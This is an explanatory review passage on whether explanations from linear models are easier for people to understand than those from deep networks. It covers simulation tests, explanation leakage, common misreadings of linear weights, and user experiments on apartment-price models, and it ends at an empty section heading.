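# Are explanations from linear models easier for people to understand than those from deep networks?

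## Linear models, deep networks and what it means to understand one

Machine learning fits a mathematical rule, called a model, to examples so that the model can make predictions about new cases. Models range in size from a few numbers to billions. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how people can make sense of models, have long regarded linear models as readable and deep networks as unreadable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) examined the common claim that linear models are preferable for this reason, and complained that papers calling a model interpretable rarely defined the word. The claim has to be tested in experiments with people, and those experiments make little sense without some definitions.

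### One review classifier, built twice

A linear model multiplies each feature of its input by a fixed weight and adds the results. Suppose a film site wants to sort reviews into positive and negative, and its model looks for only four words. "Great" has a weight of +2.0, "enjoyable" +1.5, "not" −0.6 and "boring" −2.5. The model also adds a constant, the intercept, of +0.2 to every review. For the review "Great cast, enjoyable music, boring plot" the sum is

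2.0 + 1.5 − 2.5 + 0.2 = 1.2

The other words add nothing to the sum. Logistic regression, a standard linear method for this kind of task, passes the sum z through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Since σ(1.2) is about 0.77, the model gives the review about a 77% probability of being positive. It labels a review "positive" if this probability is above one half. A linear support vector machine (SVM), another common method, doesn't compute a probability and chooses the label by whether the sum is above or below zero.

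For the review "Not boring", the sum is −0.6 − 2.5 + 0.2 = −2.9 and the probability is about 0.05, so the model classifies this mild compliment as negative. It has separate weights for "not" and "boring", and neither word can change the effect of the other. An engineer can add a feature for the pair, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call a feature interaction in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. But someone has to think of the pair, or generate pairs in bulk and accept a very long list of weights.

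A deep network learns such combinations from the examples. Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as a series of logistic regression classifiers stacked so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. A miniature version needs only one extra unit between the words and the final sum. Suppose this unit computes max(0, not + boring − 1), where each word counts as 1 if it appears and 0 if it does not. The unit then equals 1 only when both words are present, and 0 otherwise. If the final sum gives it a weight of +5.0, "Not boring" comes to −2.9 + 5.0 = 2.1, a probability of about 0.89, and the model classifies it correctly.

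After this repair, "boring" no longer has a single effect. It lowers the sum by 2.5 on its own but raises it by 2.5 in a review that already contains "not", so any list with one number beside "boring" misstates one of the two cases. With one extra unit, a reader can still work this out on paper. BERT, a language network that Google released in 2018 and that many explanation studies used in the years after, has more than a hundred million learned numbers, and its intermediate units have no labels. An engineer can print all of those numbers, but no simple step turns them into a list of words and weights.

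### Three questions under one word

People who call a model interpretable may mean that the model is simple, that its explanation is simple, or that seeing the explanation lets a person do something they could not do before.

Lipton defined the terms usually used to describe simple models. A model has *simulatability* if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. It has *decomposability* if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense on its own. A third property, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns training. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these terms, and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

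Linear models do not have these properties automatically. If simulating a model means holding all of it in mind, a person can simulate the four-word classifier but not one with 50,000 words. A short review would use only a dozen of the larger model's weights, though, so the calculation for one input may still be easy when the model is too large to survey. Lipton drew this distinction for decision trees, and it also applies to linear models. He also argued that a linear model with enough features could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

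Decomposability fails for a different reason, when a model uses features that mean little to anyone but its engineers. Jurafsky and Martin's worked example has six features, including the logarithm of the review's length. For a 66-word review, that feature is 4.19 and its illustrative weight is 0.7, so it contributes 2.93 to a final score of 0.83. Without this feature, the review would be classified as negative. A reader can see every number in the calculation and still not know why longer reviews should be more positive.

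A small linear model hardly needs a separate explanation, because the model is its own explanation. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) remark in *Evaluating Explanations* that all of a model's weights together are a complete explanation of it, and a reasonable one for a linear model with few parameters. For a deep network, that complete explanation would be a printout of weights that is useless to people. A machine could copy those weights and reproduce every prediction, so Pruthi and colleagues restricted their study to explanations that people can comprehend.

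Researchers therefore offer shorter explanations of deep networks. An attention map shows how strongly a network weighted parts of its input. LIME fits a small linear model that approximates the network near one input. A LIME explanation can look exactly like the weight list of a real linear model, with five words and five signed numbers, although a network with a hundred million parameters made the prediction. But a linear model's weights apply to every review, while LIME's apply only near the review being explained. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call an account of a model's general patterns global and an account of one decision local.

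That leaves the person. Doshi-Velez and Kim objected that the field was judging interpretability by a rule of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation:

- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts real users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the system's help.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task, so that laypeople can take part.
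- *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no people at all, only a formal stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of features with non-zero weights.

They thought the stand-in was most appropriate once experiments with people had validated that class of model. But they also described researchers who simply declare sparse linear models (those with few non-zero weights) interpretable and then optimize within that class. Without such experiments, a low number of weights doesn't show that people can understand the model.

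In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) argued that interpretability can't be measured directly and should be "defined by user behavior, not by what appeals to the modeler's intuition". Designers can vary the number of features in a model or hide its weights, and experimenters can then record what people manage to do with it.

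### Tests of understanding

Experimenters have a handful of tests to choose from. The table sets each one beside the four-word linear classifier.

| Test | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicts the model's output for an input, whether or not that output is true | Answers "negative" for "Not boring" |
| Counterfactual simulation | Predicts how a given change to the input alters the output | Predicts that "Great cast, enjoyable music, boring plot" turns negative without "enjoyable" (the sum falls to −0.3) |
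| Editing the input | Finds a change that alters the output | Hits on deleting "enjoyable" |
| Error detection | Notices that the model is wrong | Rejects the verdict on "Not boring" |
| Task accuracy | Gives the true answer, usually with the model's help | Calls "Not boring" positive |
| Self-rating | Scores the explanation or their own understanding | Gives the weight list 6 out of 7 |

Doshi-Velez and Kim's original counterfactual test was the editing task. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, switched to ready-made edits because asking people to invent their own does not scale well, and in many later studies the name refers to this version. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, apply it to models that answer questions about a passage. A predictor, in their case another language model, is given one question with the model's answer and predicts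 the model's answer to a different question on the same passage. The score is the predictor's accuracy with an explanation minus its accuracy without one.

Accuracy before an explanation needs to be subtracted from accuracy after it, because people can predict models moderately well without one. Hase and Bansal's participants, who had seen only examples of the model's behaviour, averaged about 63% on film reviews and 71% on census records, where guessing would get 50%. A study that reported 71% accuracy after an explanation, without this baseline, would therefore give little evidence that the explanation helped. Hase and Bansal also asked participants to give a rating from 1 to 7 in answer to the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it ..."

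These tests disagree, so one can't stand for the rest. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices using a linear model, and varied whether the weights were visible and whether the model used two features or eight. The predictions were the same in every version. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at forward simulation. But people who saw the weights were worse than those who didn't at correcting the model when it badly overpriced two odd apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

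### When the explanation gives the answer away

In forward simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim defined it, the person receives an explanation together with the input. Taken literally, this lets the person read the answer off the explanation. Suppose the explanation of "Not boring" shows that its parts added −0.6, −2.5 and +0.2 to the sum. The person sees mostly negative numbers and correctly answers "negative", without having learned anything about how the model will classify the next review. Hase and Bansal pointed out that a LIME explanation gives a predicted probability, which almost states the output, and they found three earlier studies that had tested people on the same items that had been explained to them.

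Researchers call this leakage. Pruthi and colleagues describe an extreme case, a "Trojan" explanation that highlights the first word of the text when the output is 0 and the second word when it is 1. Anyone who works out this rule can predict the model's output perfectly, even though the meaning of the highlighted words is irrelevant.

Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by never showing participants the explanation for an input they were being tested on, so any gain had to come from what they had learned from other inputs. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, participants could see the explanation of the original input while they predicted the output for an edited version.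 Half of the edits left the prediction unchanged, so repeating the original answer would be right only half the time. The forward test relies on memory, and some participants said they struggled to retain what they had learned. Pruthi and colleagues, who trained software "students" in place of people, also withheld explanations at test time.

Explanations in ordinary sentences are harder to keep from giving away the model's output, because people who explain a choice usually name it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, counted an explanation as leaking if an observer could work out the model's output from the explanation alone, without the input. With a language model as the observer, human-written explanations leaked about 85% of the time on a set of commonsense questions and about 97% on a set of sentence pairs. Hase and colleagues did not penalize explanations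 for leaking. They computed the gain in simulation accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking items, then averaged the two with equal weight so that the larger group would not dominate the result.

The problem persists. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of people and replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0" to make the models rely on the explanations. They then added a dummy explanation that only named the predicted class, for instance by putting "surgeon" next to "Class_0". The dummy beat every real method in its category, and they now recommend including one like it as a baseline.

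Leakage complicates any comparison of linear and deep models. A list of weights is the same for every review, so a person who can see it during the test must still find the relevant words and add up their weights. When the review already has each word's contribution marked, most of that work is done. The two displays therefore test quite different abilities, even though both come from the same linear model.

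A second way to score well without understanding the model is to ignore it and give the true answer. If a model is right on 90% of reviews, a person who reads every review correctly will match its predictions 90% of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions of each class, which limits this strategy to 50% accuracy.

### The task, the model and the model's errors

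*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) builds a general framework on this difference between knowing the truth and knowing the model. A function f gives the true label of each input, and a function g gives the model's label. The model's error z is 1 where the two labels differ and 0 where they agree. For "Not boring" and the linear classifier, f is positive, g is negative and z is 1. A person approximates each function, and may approximate one well and another poorly.

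Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers with human experiments and could match every behavioural measure to one of the three kinds of understanding. Forward and counterfactual simulation measure how well people understand the model, decisions to trust or overrule a prediction measure how well they understand its errors, and task accuracy measures how well they understand the task. In a two-class problem where people can see the prediction, understanding the errors and understanding the task are equivalent, because anyone who knows whether the prediction is wrong also knows the correct class.

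How much an explanation helps depends on what people already know about the task. In what Chen and colleagues call emulation tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review, human judgment supplies the true labels, so people already know f. In discovery tasks, such as spotting fake reviews or predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, they do not. According to the framework's main theorem, if people have no intuitions about the task and can see the model's prediction, an explanation computed from the model alone cannot improve their understanding of the task or of the model's errors, because it contains no information about the truth beyond what the prediction gave them. It can still improve their understanding of the model when the prediction is hidden.

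They illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language. An explanation that highlights "basketball" can teach the alien that this string of symbols goes with the model's sports category, but not what sport is or when the model has made a mistake.

The theorem holds whether or not the model is deep. A person could memorize a linear model's weights and simulate it perfectly without getting any better at the task.

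Explanations help people catch a model's errors because people have intuitions to check them against. A reader may object that the model relies on an irrelevant feature or uses a relevant one in the wrong direction. Chen and colleagues tested the role of intuition by asking 242 online participants to judge from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants also saw a simulated model's prediction and a highlighted feature. They agreed with the model 71% of the time when the features were renamed "A" and "B", against 54% when they could see what the features were. Among the 70 participants who held the expected views about income, agreement with identical predictions was 91% when the explanation fitted those views and 84% when it did not. Chen and colleagues offer these results as supporting evidence, not as a direct test of the theorem, which assumes that people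 make rational use of whatever information they get.

### The case for linear models in four steps

The common argument that linear models are easier to understand has four steps, though few papers write out all of them:

1. The weights of a linear model are the model itself.
2. People can read weights.
3. Explanations of deep networks are only approximations.
4. People therefore understand linear models better than deep networks.

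Its best-known advocate is Rudin (2018), who defends a wider family of interpretable models, including short lists of rules, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that these models provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model computes whether or not they look convincing. She also argues that sparsity makes models easier to read, citing the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. If an explanation of a deep network matched it perfectly, she argues, the explanation would equal the network, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Rudin adds that interpretability depends on the domain and that sparsity does not help in every domain.

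Each step can be tested. For the weights, researchers can check whether the list a person sees contains everything that determines the output, including any preprocessing of the features. For readability, they can ask people to predict the model's output with the weights in view (forward simulation) and check what people conclude from a weight's size and sign. For the approximation, they can measure the share of inputs on which the simple substitute and the network agree, though Rudin warns that a substitute can match a model's predictions while using different features.

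The conclusion must be tested separately because it does not follow from the other three steps. A person might be confused by an exact list of 5,000 weights but do well with a rough five-word summary. A fair experiment would give one group a linear model with its weights and another group a deep network with its explanation, use the same inputs for both, and measure how much each group improves on people who saw no explanation. It would also balance each model's right and wrong predictions. Otherwise, people who only guess the correct answer will seem to understand whichever model is more accurate.

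## What the weights of a linear model say and how they are misread

The argument for linear models begins with the claim that the weights are the model itself, which is correct as a description of the arithmetic. But people usually also read a weight as a measure of how much a feature matters, or of how the world works, and those readings can be wrong even when every weight is listed accurately.

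### What one weight means

A weight is the amount by which the model's output changes when one feature increases by one unit and all the others stay the same. In logistic regression, this output is the sum z, before the sigmoid turns it into a probability. This sum is the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, where the odds are the probability of one class divided by the probability of the other. Adding w to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^w. In an example from the chapter *Logistic Regression* in Christoph Molnar's online textbook, a weight of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds for each extra unit of the feature.

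In the film-review classifier, "enjoyable" has a weight of +1.5, so it multiplies the odds of a positive label by about 4.5 in any review, but its effect on the probability varies from review to review. Removing it from "Great cast, enjoyable music, boring plot" lowers the probability from 0.77 to 0.43, while removing it from "Great cast, enjoyable music" lowers it only from 0.98 to 0.90. Someone who thinks in percentages therefore can't describe the word's effect with a single number, even in a model this small.

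### Weight, contribution and importance

A feature's contribution to one prediction is its weight times its value in the input. Feature importance has no agreed definition, but people usually use the term to mean how much a feature changes the output across a whole dataset.

A feature can contribute a lot to a score without helping much to distinguish one case from another. The review-length feature in Jurafsky and Martin's example made a large contribution, 2.93. But if nearly all reviews were about the same length, nearly all would get about the same contribution, and the feature would do little to separate good reviews from bad ones. Lipton made a similar point in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a 2015 article for the data-science site KDnuggets, where he wrote that a high weight may explain little if the feature takes the same value 95% of the time.

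A cruder mistake is to compare weights as if they had the same units. Suppose a model scores parcels by adding 0.3 for each decimetre of length and 0.5 for each kilogram of mass. Mass seems to matter more. If an engineer records length in metres instead, the weight on length becomes 3.0 and length seems to matter six times as much as mass, although no prediction has changed. *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020) uses the same change of units to argue that weights are not a general guide to importance. The weighted quantities can still be added, because the weight 0.3 is in points per decimetre and 0.5 is in points per kilogram, so both products are in points. The paper therefore goes too far when it also argues that a weighted sum of unlike quantities, such as blood pressure and temperature,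 has no medical meaning.

A common remedy is to multiply each weight by the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a page in the manual of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, does this for a model of wages in a 1985 survey of 534 American workers. The table gives some of the model's weights and the approximate products.

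| Feature | Weight | Standard deviation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in a union (1 or 0) | −0.117 | 0.38 | −0.04 |
| Education (years) | +0.055 | 2.6 | +0.14 |
| Experience (years) | +0.035 | 12.4 | +0.43 |
| Age (years) | −0.031 | 11.7 | −0.36 |

Union membership has the largest weight and the smallest product. The page's commentary also wrongly gives the weight for age, −0.031, as a loss of 0.031 dollars an hour per year. The model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the wage, so each additional year multiplies the wage by 10^−0.031, or about 0.93. For someone earning $10 an hour, that is a loss of about 70 cents, more than twenty times the stated amount. This mistake appears in the manual's own warning about coefficients, so ordinary users will probably make it too.

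### When features move together

The weight for age implies a 7% loss for every year, even though older workers in the survey tended to earn more, because it describes a change in age with all other features staying the same. For each of the five workers whose records scikit-learn prints, experience equals age minus years of education minus 6. If that holds for everyone, nobody can get a year older while education and experience stay the same. A person who works for another year gains a year of both age and experience, and the two weights add up to +0.004, a raise of about 1%.

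An exact relation of this kind also means that different sets of weights can fit the data equally well. An engineer could add 1 to the weights of education and experience, subtract 1 from the weight of age, add 6 to the intercept, and get the same prediction for every worker. Lipton's point that training a linear model leads to a unique solution therefore holds only if no feature is an exact combination of the others, or if the training method includes a penalty that picks out one solution.

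Features don't have to be perfectly related to cause this trouble, which statisticians call collinearity. scikit-learn refitted the wage model 25 times, leaving out a different fifth of the workers each time. Whenever experience had a positive weight, age had a negative one, and vice versa. With a stronger penalty on large weights (ridge regression), both weights became positive and small, and the predictions were about as good as before. With a penalty that pushes weights to exactly zero (the lasso), the model dropped one of the two features. So a reader asking whether age raises or lowers wages can get a different answer from each model. According to the page, a feature with a weight of zero may still be related to the outcome, because the model may have found the same information in other features.

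The choice of features can also reverse a weight's sign. Lipton mentions that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Suppose, for example, that unvaccinated young people have a 5% risk of flu, unvaccinated old people have a 20% risk, and vaccination lowers each risk by 3 percentage points. If 80% of vaccinated people are old but only 20% of unvaccinated people are, the average risk is 14% among the vaccinated and 8% among the unvaccinated. A linear model with vaccination as its only feature gives it a weight of +6 points. Adding age as a feature changes that weight to −3 points. Both models describe the averages correctly, but a patient who used the first to decide whether to get vaccinated would skip the vaccine.

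### A weight on pure noise

A feature can even have a large weight when it carries no information about the target. Neuroscientists often train linear classifiers on brain recordings and then look at the weights to see which parts of the brain are involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained why this can go wrong. They imagined one channel that records a brain signal mixed with a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and another that records only the disturbance:

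x1 = signal + noise

x2 = noise

The best linear model is x1 − x2, with weights of +1 and −1, because x1 is the signal plus noise and x2 is the same noise alone. If the signal is 3, the output is 3 whether the noise is 5 (8 − 5) or 50 (53 − 50). The two weights are equal in size, yet x2 alone contains no information about the signal. Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation doesn't solve the problem, since the two features vary almost equally when the noise is much stronger than the signal.

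In a second example, two classes differ on average only in the first of two channels, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second alone has 0.04. The best linear combination reaches 0.92, and it gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. A surgeon who used such weights to locate a brain function could operate in the wrong place.

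Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction for people who want that map. For a model with a single output, they compute the covariance between each channel and the output, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. The second channel gets a score of zero in both examples. They call these scores an activation pattern and show that the weights can replace it only when the channels are uncorrelated, which is almost never true of real brain data. But the pattern is a poor guide to the model's calculations. Raising x2 while holding x1 fixed lowers the output by the same amount, as the weight of −1 implies, even though x2 scores zero in the pattern.

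Suppressors also occur outside brain recordings. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may use age to correct the reading. Similarly, a hiring model with a non-zero weight on sex might be using sex to predict performance or to remove the influence of sex from some other feature, and you can't tell which from the weight alone. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a general formula for the suppressor's weight. Under this formula, x2 would need a weight of −10 if it picked up the noise at a tenth of its strength in x1. The paper concludes that such cases refute the common view that linear models are easy to interpret.

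The two-channel examples don't show that explanations from deep networks are any easier to understand. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that the gradient, a standard way to explain a network's output, is identical to the weights when the model is linear, so it credits suppressors too. According to Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, LIME and many other feature attributions have the same fault, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) treats it as a current problem for networks. The two-channel examples also don't show how often suppressors get large weights in practice.

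### Long lists and engineered features

A very long list of weights is hard to summarize and hard to hold in mind, as Lipton pointed out in the KDnuggets article. A person facing a million features, as in genomics, will want a summary of the most prominent ones, but the evidence may be spread across all of them. Suppose the five largest contributions to a prediction add up to +2 and thousands of tiny ones add up to −3. The prediction is negative, but a summary of the top five suggests it is positive. The full list is still exact, but the summary a person reads is an approximation, which is the weakness attributed to deep networks.

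Lipton also describes a trade-off between accuracy and understandable features. Networks usually take raw or lightly processed inputs, such as the words of a review, while a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to perform as well. One common transformation, TF-IDF, multiplies a word's frequency in a document by a measure of its rarity in the whole collection, so adding reviews to the collection can change the value of a word in an existing review. He cites his own work on medical time series, where linear models approached the accuracy of recurrent networks (deep networks that process sequences) only by using features that were hard to understand. He concluded that linear models are "not strictly more interpretable" than deep ones, and that the answer depends on which kind of interpretability a person means.

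Rudin disputes how often this trade-off arises. She writes that logistic regression often performs about as well as deep networks, after preprocessing, when the data are a table of naturally meaningful features. Her point would apply to many medical and criminal records. It applies less to images or free text, where somebody first has to construct the meaningful features.

### Salih and Wang's objections

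Salih and Wang (2024) make the broadest criticism in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* They list eight difficulties and recommend treating linear and complex models the same when explaining them. Some of their objections are much stronger than others.

Collinearity is a serious problem when interpreting the weights of a linear model. Curved relationships can also mislead readers. Hotel bookings in a tourist city, for example, may rise with temperature up to a point and then fall as it gets hotter. A straight line fitted to such data could be almost flat, and a reader might wrongly conclude that temperature makes no difference to bookings. Preprocessing can hide a feature's influence too. Researchers sometimes remove the effect of sex from the other features before training. The list of weights then has no entry for sex, even though sex affects the numbers that go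 into the model.

Three other objections, all from Salih and Wang, also fail. A linear model can explain an individual decision, such as a rejected mortgage application, because multiplying each weight by the applicant's value for that feature gives an exact breakdown of the applicant's score. Salih and Wang claim it can't, because its coefficients are averages over the training data. With two classes, anything that adds to the log-odds of one subtracts the same amount from the other, so logistic regression does show how features contribute to each class, though they say it doesn't. Dividing each weight by that feature's standard deviation recovers the original units, which they worry are lost when the features are standardized.

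Two more of the eight points, uncertainty and fairness, have little to do with reading a fitted model. A confidence interval describes how precisely the data determine a weight, and a person can understand an unfair model perfectly. The paper also accepts, near its end, that all its points could apply to any machine-learning model. Problems that all models share can't show that linear models are as hard to understand as deep networks, which have the additional problem of unlabelled intermediate units.

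### Which readings survive

Defenders of linear models can reply that nearly all these faults lie in the conclusions people draw about the world. The weight of −1 on x2 accurately describes what the model does with x2. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes evidence, which is objective information taken from a model, from the interpretation that people attach to it. In those terms, the weight is good evidence, and concluding from it that x2 carries information about the signal is a bad interpretation.

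The reply is sound, provided the person also has the intercept, the units and the recipe for turning raw inputs into features. It supports some readings and not others:

| Reading | When it holds |
|---|---|
| Raising this feature by one unit, with the others fixed, changes the output by its weight | Always, though in logistic regression the output is the log-odds |
| This feature added its weight times its value to this prediction | Always, on the same terms |
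| The feature with the largest weight moves the output most | Only if the features vary on a comparable scale, and with care if they are correlated |
| A positive weight means that the feature and the target rise together | In ordinary linear regression, if the features are uncorrelated |
| A non-zero weight means that the feature alone is informative about the target | Not in general, because of suppressors |
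| A zero weight means that the feature is unrelated to the target | Not in general, because a correlated feature may have taken its place |
| Changing the feature in the real world would change the outcome | Only with separate evidence about causes |

A person needs only the first two rows to do forward simulation or to work out how an edited input will change the output. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can do these calculations with the list in front of them.

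Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that facts about the model alone are not enough for the purposes people usually have, such as checking its quality or finding something to change in the world. Checking an explanation against prior beliefs, which Chen and colleagues described as a way to spot errors, can also mislead. A doctor who knows that age has no bearing on the disease, and who sees a large weight on age in the blood-pressure model, would have good grounds by that method to reject the model. But the model would be right, and the doctor would have correctly understood the weight's role in the calculation.

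## How well people can follow a linear model

Most adults can do the multiplication and addition needed to work out a linear model's output from its weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments on apartment prices to test whether people do this, and whether they then use the model more wisely. They recruited 3,800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They registered their hypotheses in advance, and several turned out to be wrong.

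### A formula with three numbers

The simpler of their two models priced apartments on New York's Upper West Side at $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. An apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet therefore comes to

350,000 + 925,000 − 260,000 = $1,015,000

The larger model kept these three numbers and added weights for six more features, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Both models explained about 82% of the variation in prices. The researchers rounded all predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose ordinary apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions matched, so that only the presentation of the model differed between groups.

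In the first experiment, participants studied ten apartments along with the model's predictions and the real sale prices. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. Everyone could see all eight features of an apartment, even when the model used only two. A fifth group had no model. The table gives the average errors for the ten ordinary apartments among the twelve new ones.

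| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model | Error against the real sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
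| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The people shown the two-feature formula had the smallest simulation error, but they can't all have calculated the prediction from it. An exact calculation would have differed from the displayed prediction only by rounding, which was at most $50,000. Their average error was $132,000, on apartments worth about $1.2 million, which suggests that many of them were estimating or ignoring the formula.

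The group with eight visible weights did worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. This fits poorly with Rudin's rule of thumb of seven items, give or take two, which would allow eight. Multiplying and adding eight items is harder than holding them in mind. The larger model also had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, because that total overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that some participants took this for a mistake. If so, this is another case of collinearity confusing people, here when they were only trying to predict the model's output.

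Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices at a tenth of the originals, to check that New York's prices hadn't confused people. They found the same ranking. Simulation errors were $12,000 with two visible weights and $26,000 with eight, compared with $20,000 and $22,000 when the weights were hidden.

### Seeing the formula and following it

Participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. Its average error on the ten ordinary apartments was about $180,000, while people who adjusted its predictions were off by well over $230,000. People with the two-feature formula stayed no closer to the model than people with the hidden eight-feature version, although the researchers had expected them to. The two groups' estimates differed from the model's by $155,000 and $151,000, a gap well within chance.

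The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $50,000, so it could have missed a small benefit from seeing the weights. But averaged over both model sizes, people who saw the weights deviated from the model by about $12,000 more than people who didn't. This difference was statistically significant in the first experiment but not in the second.

Seeing the formula didn't help, partly because weights show how a model calculates, not how often it is right. In Chen and colleagues' terms, they help a person understand the model but not its errors. The evidence about accuracy came from the ten training apartments, which every group with a model saw. A visible formula also gives people something to object to. Participants could see that the smaller model ignored bedrooms and maintenance fees, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that some may have thought it too simple. Nobody had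 told them that the other six features would add almost nothing.

A model may predict very well who goes to the cinema each week, but you should overrule it if you know that someone has just broken a leg. Psychologists who study judgment call this the broken-leg problem. But people also overrule models for much weaker reasons.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula reported slightly more confidence in the model's predictions than people whose eight-feature model was hidden, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed the model no more closely. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

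Distance from the model is an imperfect measure of following, because a person may have had a similar price in mind anyway. The third experiment, with 1,000 new recruits, therefore measured *weight of advice*, the share of the distance to the model's prediction that a person moves after seeing it:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard of any model, then saw the model and revised their estimates. Weight of advice is the fraction of the gap between the first estimate and the model's prediction that a participant closes, so someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again, weight of advice did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Relabelling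 the hidden model as a "Human Expert" made no difference either.

### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues deliberately ended the test with two apartments that the two-feature model would overprice. One was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that sold for $649,000, which the model priced at $1.19 million. The other was an invented 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at about $1.5 million. They designed these cases by reading the model's weights. A model that adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the home's size, will obviously overprice a tiny apartment with many bathrooms. The researchers remark that this would have been harder to work out with a black box, so seeing the weights did help an expert who was looking for faults, as advocates of linear models promise.

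Participants who could see the same formula did worse than those who couldn't. In both of the first two experiments, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment. For the two-bathroom apartment, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people strayed from the model, but those who saw them ended up further from the true price. People who had no model priced that apartment more accurately than those who had one.

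The researchers considered two explanations. One is anchoring, people's tendency to stay near a number they have just seen. When participants gave their final estimate, their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. People with the formula had correctly guessed that the prediction would be high. People without it had guessed lower, apparently assuming that the model would allow for the strange layout, and this mistaken guess pulled their estimates towards a sensible price. The other explanation is information overload, in which people busy with the model's numbers may not notice that the apartment itself is odd.

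In the third experiment, people priced each apartment before seeing the model's prediction, and those who could see the model's weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who couldn't. This fits both explanations, because pricing the apartment first made people look at it closely and also left their own price on the screen as an alternative to the model's.

To separate the two, the fourth experiment had its 800 participants use only the two-feature model and no longer asked them to guess its predictions, which removed the anchor. The harm from visible weights still returned, both for the three-bathroom apartment and for an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half of the participants also saw a red message warning them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who saw it moved further from the model's price, and among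 them the difference between visible and hidden weights was no longer significant.

So the effect doesn't require anchoring on a simulated prediction. What remains may not be overload, because the formula had only three numbers. Perhaps the formula drew attention to bathrooms and floor area and away from bedrooms, or perhaps a price looks more justified when it is broken down into parts. A warning that names bedrooms and bathrooms would correct any of these problems, and the researchers did not record how participants reasoned, so the study can't show which explanation is right. The warning also pointed to exactly what was wrong, whereas a real system would have to detect the odd case by itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to do this, but asking people for their own estimate first would be simpler.

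The "black box" in these experiments was the same kind of linear model with its weights hidden, not a deep network. The results therefore show how seeing the weights helps and hinders people, but not whether the same people would have done better or worse with a deep network that came with explanations.

### Weights and rules for the same network

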